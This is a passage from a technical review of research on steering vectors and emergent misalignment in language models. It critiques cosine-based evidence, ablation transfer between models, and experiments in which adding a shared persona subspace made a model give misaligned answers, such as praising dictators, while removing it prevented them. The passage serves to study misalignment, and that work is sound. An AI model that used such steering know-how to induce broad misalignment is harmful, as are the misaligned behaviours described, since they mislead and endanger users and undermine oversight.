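Half the sum of these two cosines therefore estimates o, and half their difference estimates e. The table gives both estimates for the published averages, with the two groups weighted equally.

| Model | Among good traits | Among bad traits | Between groups | Offset o | Opposed component e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.38 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
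| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.34 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.45 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

A share can't be negative, so the small negative values mean the model doesn't fit perfectly. Still, none of the four language models shows any sign of a positive offset. Such an offset could arise if, for example, the positive prompts were longer or more emphatic than the negative ones. All seven vectors would then share that difference, which would raise the cosines between the groups.

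The study states that the cosines within each group are positive in every model. The averages support this for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. In these models, the average size of the 21 cosines, ignoring signs, equals the average they would have if every sign fitted the two groups, so all the signs must fit, apart from those of any cosines very close to zero. In the Qwen model, the two averages differ by 0.05, so the cosines with unexpected signs add up to about 0.5 in size.

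Even a perfect division into the two groups is only moderately surprising, since a single dominant direction would produce it 1 time in 64 among seven unrelated traits. The models also received the same prompts, so they are not independent tests. The study applies whitening and a null distribution to drift during fine-tuning, but not to the cosines between traits.

Negative cosines can also result from centering, which wasn't done here, or from defining the poles of different traits as opposites, which was partly done. One of the negative prompts for power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", which is almost the positive pole of corrigibility. One of the negative prompts for harmlessness tells the model to ignore safety and ethics.

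If all the prompts contrast roughly the same decent assistant with roughly the same bad one, the vectors for good traits contain the difference between these two characters, and the vectors for bad traits contain its reverse. This would produce the pattern in the table even if the traits had nothing else in common. The model must still represent the two characters differently, so the pattern is some evidence for a general good-to-bad direction. It is weaker evidence that sycophancy itself lies along that direction, because the sycophancy vector uses the decent assistant as its baseline. This explanation would fail if sycophancy and honesty still had a negative cosine when each was measured against a neutral counterpart.

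Reversing the vectors for the four good traits turns them into vectors for dishonesty, harmfulness, unhelpfulness and resistance to correction. In three of the models, essentially all 21 cosines would then be positive, and a reader who saw only these cosines could not tell the opposed component from a shared offset.

### Personality frameworks with nearly perpendicular vectors

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* (2025) compares the vectors for three sets of traits in three families of models. It reports their effective rank, which would be 100 percent if the vectors used as many independent directions as there are traits. The vectors for two established personality frameworks, the Big Five (OCEAN) and the Myers-Briggs types (MBTI), are nearly perpendicular, with an effective rank of 97 to 99 percent. The vectors for an ad hoc collection of traits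 have an effective rank of 85 percent.

There are several definitions of effective rank. If it is the participation ratio of the set divided by the number of vectors k, it equals

1 / (1 + (k − 1)q)

where q is the average squared cosine. For the five OCEAN traits, 97 to 99 percent then corresponds to typical cosines of 0.05 to 0.09. For a set of seven traits, 85 percent corresponds to about 0.17. By the same formula, the seven traits in the Llama model above have an effective rank of at most 55 percent, so they are far more closely related than this ad hoc collection. Other definitions of effective rank would allow somewhat larger cosines.

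If all three sets went through the same procedure, that procedure can't be adding a large common component to every vector, because the personality trait vectors would share it too. But these traits are an imperfect control for vices. Prompts for extraversion or openness are less extreme than prompts for malice, and psychologists designed the Big Five to be largely independent of one another.

The study concludes that independence depends mainly on the design of the framework, not on the model. Similarity may also depend mainly on that design. If a researcher's list of vices includes malice, cruelty and spite, the vectors for these three should have high cosines with one another because the words mean nearly the same thing. Those cosines would be real, but they would be of little use in judging whether malice resembles sycophancy.

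### Removing one model's direction from another

If removing a direction from a model's activations changes its behavior, the model probably uses something along that direction. Nadaf summarizes two such experiments by Soligo and colleagues. They took a misalignment direction from layer 24 of one model and removed it at every layer, which reduced the share of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 percent. Removing it only at layer 24 reduced the share to 4 percent. Removing the same direction from two models with different training data and different kinds of adapter reduced their misalignment by 90 and 78 percent.

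Some of this transfer follows from the cosines. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, removing one also removes 64 percent of the other's squared length. The experiment adds evidence that the removed part affects behavior, which cosines alone can't show. It doesn't identify what that part represents, because a shared offset that the model needs in order to misbehave would give the same result.

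Li and colleagues found a case in which removing another model's misalignment direction made a model more misaligned. Their Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it increased the rate to 15.28 percent. This is strong evidence that misaligned models do not all use one shared direction in the same way.

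The increase is hard to interpret. The two directions have an average cosine of −0.04, so removing the insecure-code direction should have little effect on the medical one. The removal may have deleted something else that the model needs. Removing a direction usually means setting the activation's component along it to zero, which deletes the component's average as well as its variation. Deleting the average can do great damage, as it did when Sun and colleagues zeroed massive activations, and the insecure-code direction might likewise overlap with a constant that helps keep the medical model well behaved. Li and colleagues could test this by replacing the component with its average, and by removing an unrelated direction for comparison, which their experiment didn't do.

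Nadaf cites another result in which opposing a "bad" direction made a model worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) pushed a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from a misaligned persona throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 24 to 51 percent. They suggest that training compensated for the push. They used only one training run per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

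### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behavior can't single out one steering vector. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the model's next-token scores by approximately

αJv

where J is the matrix of the scores' sensitivities to each coordinate. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and v + v₀ steers the model just as v does.

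Ineffective components would make cosines between steering vectors unreliable in both directions. If two perpendicular steering vectors of length 1 have unrelated effects, adding the same ineffective vector of length 2, perpendicular to both, raises their cosine from 0 to 4/5 = 0.8 without changing their effects. If two copies of one steering vector of length 1 each have a different ineffective vector of length 2 added, their effects remain identical, but their cosine falls from 1 to 1/5 = 0.2 when the ineffective vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the steering vector.

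The mathematical argument has a gap in practice. It requires v₀ to have no effect on any prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that does nothing on one may matter on another. Models also have more words in their vocabulary than coordinates in their activations, so J could in principle respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect that it responds to far fewer, but they didn't measure this. The argument undermines the inference that a vector must be the trait's true direction because it steers well, but it doesn't make the trait vector itself ambiguous, since the two sets of activations determine their difference of means exactly.

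One study built vectors for formality, politeness and humor in a Qwen and a Llama model, then added random perpendicular vectors to them. It scored the steered texts by counting telltale words and measuring features such as sentence length. Scores from the original and altered vectors differed on average by only 0.08 standard deviations in the Qwen model and 0.10 in the Llama model.

These results are much weaker evidence than they seem. Steering with only the random vectors produced scores 96 to 101 percent as high as steering with the trait vector. Either random directions make text polite and funny or, more plausibly, the steering barely changed the scores. Raj's larger set of steering tests supports the second explanation, since random vectors had almost no average effect there. Venkatesh and Kurapath also equate a difference of 0.022 with less than 2.5 percent, so the formality scores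 appear to have been close to 0.9 out of 1, which left little room for an increase. A comparison with unsteered text would show whether steering changed the scores.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that making the trait vectors exactly perpendicular had a negligible effect on behavior. The paper used the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which takes the vectors in order and removes from each one its overlap with those before it.

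That could mean that the shared component has little influence on what the model writes, or that the procedure removed too little of it to matter. In a set of seven vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.17, even the last one, which changes the most, keeps 95 percent of its length. Kuli's emotion vectors were much more similar to one another and lost much of their effect when he removed what they shared. The result therefore doesn't carry over to vice vectors with cosines of 0.8.

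### The case for a real common direction

Nadaf's main experiments offer evidence for convergence that doesn't rely on cosines between fine-tuned models. They start from a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning, so drift can't have contributed to the directions he found. Differences in the responses' wording can't have contributed either, because the model read identical responses after the reckless and cautious prompts. From these readings he extracted four directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports, and combined them into a shared subspace.

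He then intervened on the subspace in both directions:

- Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to 0. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 percent.

- Adding it to the original model raised the rate from 0 to 45.4 percent as the strength increased, while at least 98 percent of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

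The subspace also overlaps with the direction of the default assistant (average cosine 0.565), so its effects might have come from a general departure from that assistant. But when Nadaf took out the overlap and repeated the removal experiment, the rate was still 0.

This is much better evidence than a high cosine, because it shows that directions present before fine-tuning can both produce and prevent broad misalignment. It also fits the two-group pattern among the seven traits and the transfer between models that Soligo and colleagues found. Geometric artifacts can explain why vectors look alike, but they don't explain as easily why adding a shared component to a well-behaved model makes it misbehave on unrelated questions.

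The geometric part of Nadaf's case is less impressive. The subspaces for the four subjects have an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical, which he reports is 657 times the overlap of random subspaces. But random subspaces are an isotropic null. The subspaces he built in a similar way for writing style overlap even more between subjects, at 0.801. He replies, fairly, that the contrast between formal and casual writing is naturally similar in medicine and in code. The shared persona subspace also has an overlap of only 0.182 with the one for style and 0.097 with the one for topic, so it isn't simply a style direction. Still, high overlap between subjects is evidently not unusual for vectors built this way.

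The removal experiment is harder to interpret because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, or perhaps any character. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but probably contained a smaller share of the activations, so removing it may have been less disruptive. Subspaces for harmless but equally vivid characters, such as a melodramatic or absent-minded one, would be a better control for both interventions.

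All four subjects also use the same contrast, between recklessness and caution. The experiments therefore show that one vice has much the same representation across subjects and can lead to broad misalignment, but they don't test whether malice or sycophancy would give the same subspace. One could argue that a direction that produces emergent misalignment must be fairly general, because emergent misalignment includes behavior well beyond recklessness, such as praising dictators. A more direct test would be to build subspaces for several vices with Nadaf's method and add each one to the original model.

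Li and colleagues offer a reason to doubt that fine-tuning simply switches on a general "bad" direction. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of models and datasets. When they instead used a system prompt to make the original models act evil, they found no consistent relationship, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models.

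This evidence also has weaknesses. The distances come from cosines between raw activations, so rogue dimensions may strongly influence which prompts count as close. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to misbehave. Even if distance does affect misbehavior, a common direction could still be involved, because training could strengthen that direction more for prompts that resemble the training data. Measuring how far each prompt's activation moves along Nadaf's subspace during fine-tuning would help decide between these accounts. If activations move furthest for the prompts with the most harmful answers, misbehavior can depend on distance from the training data and still use a common direction.
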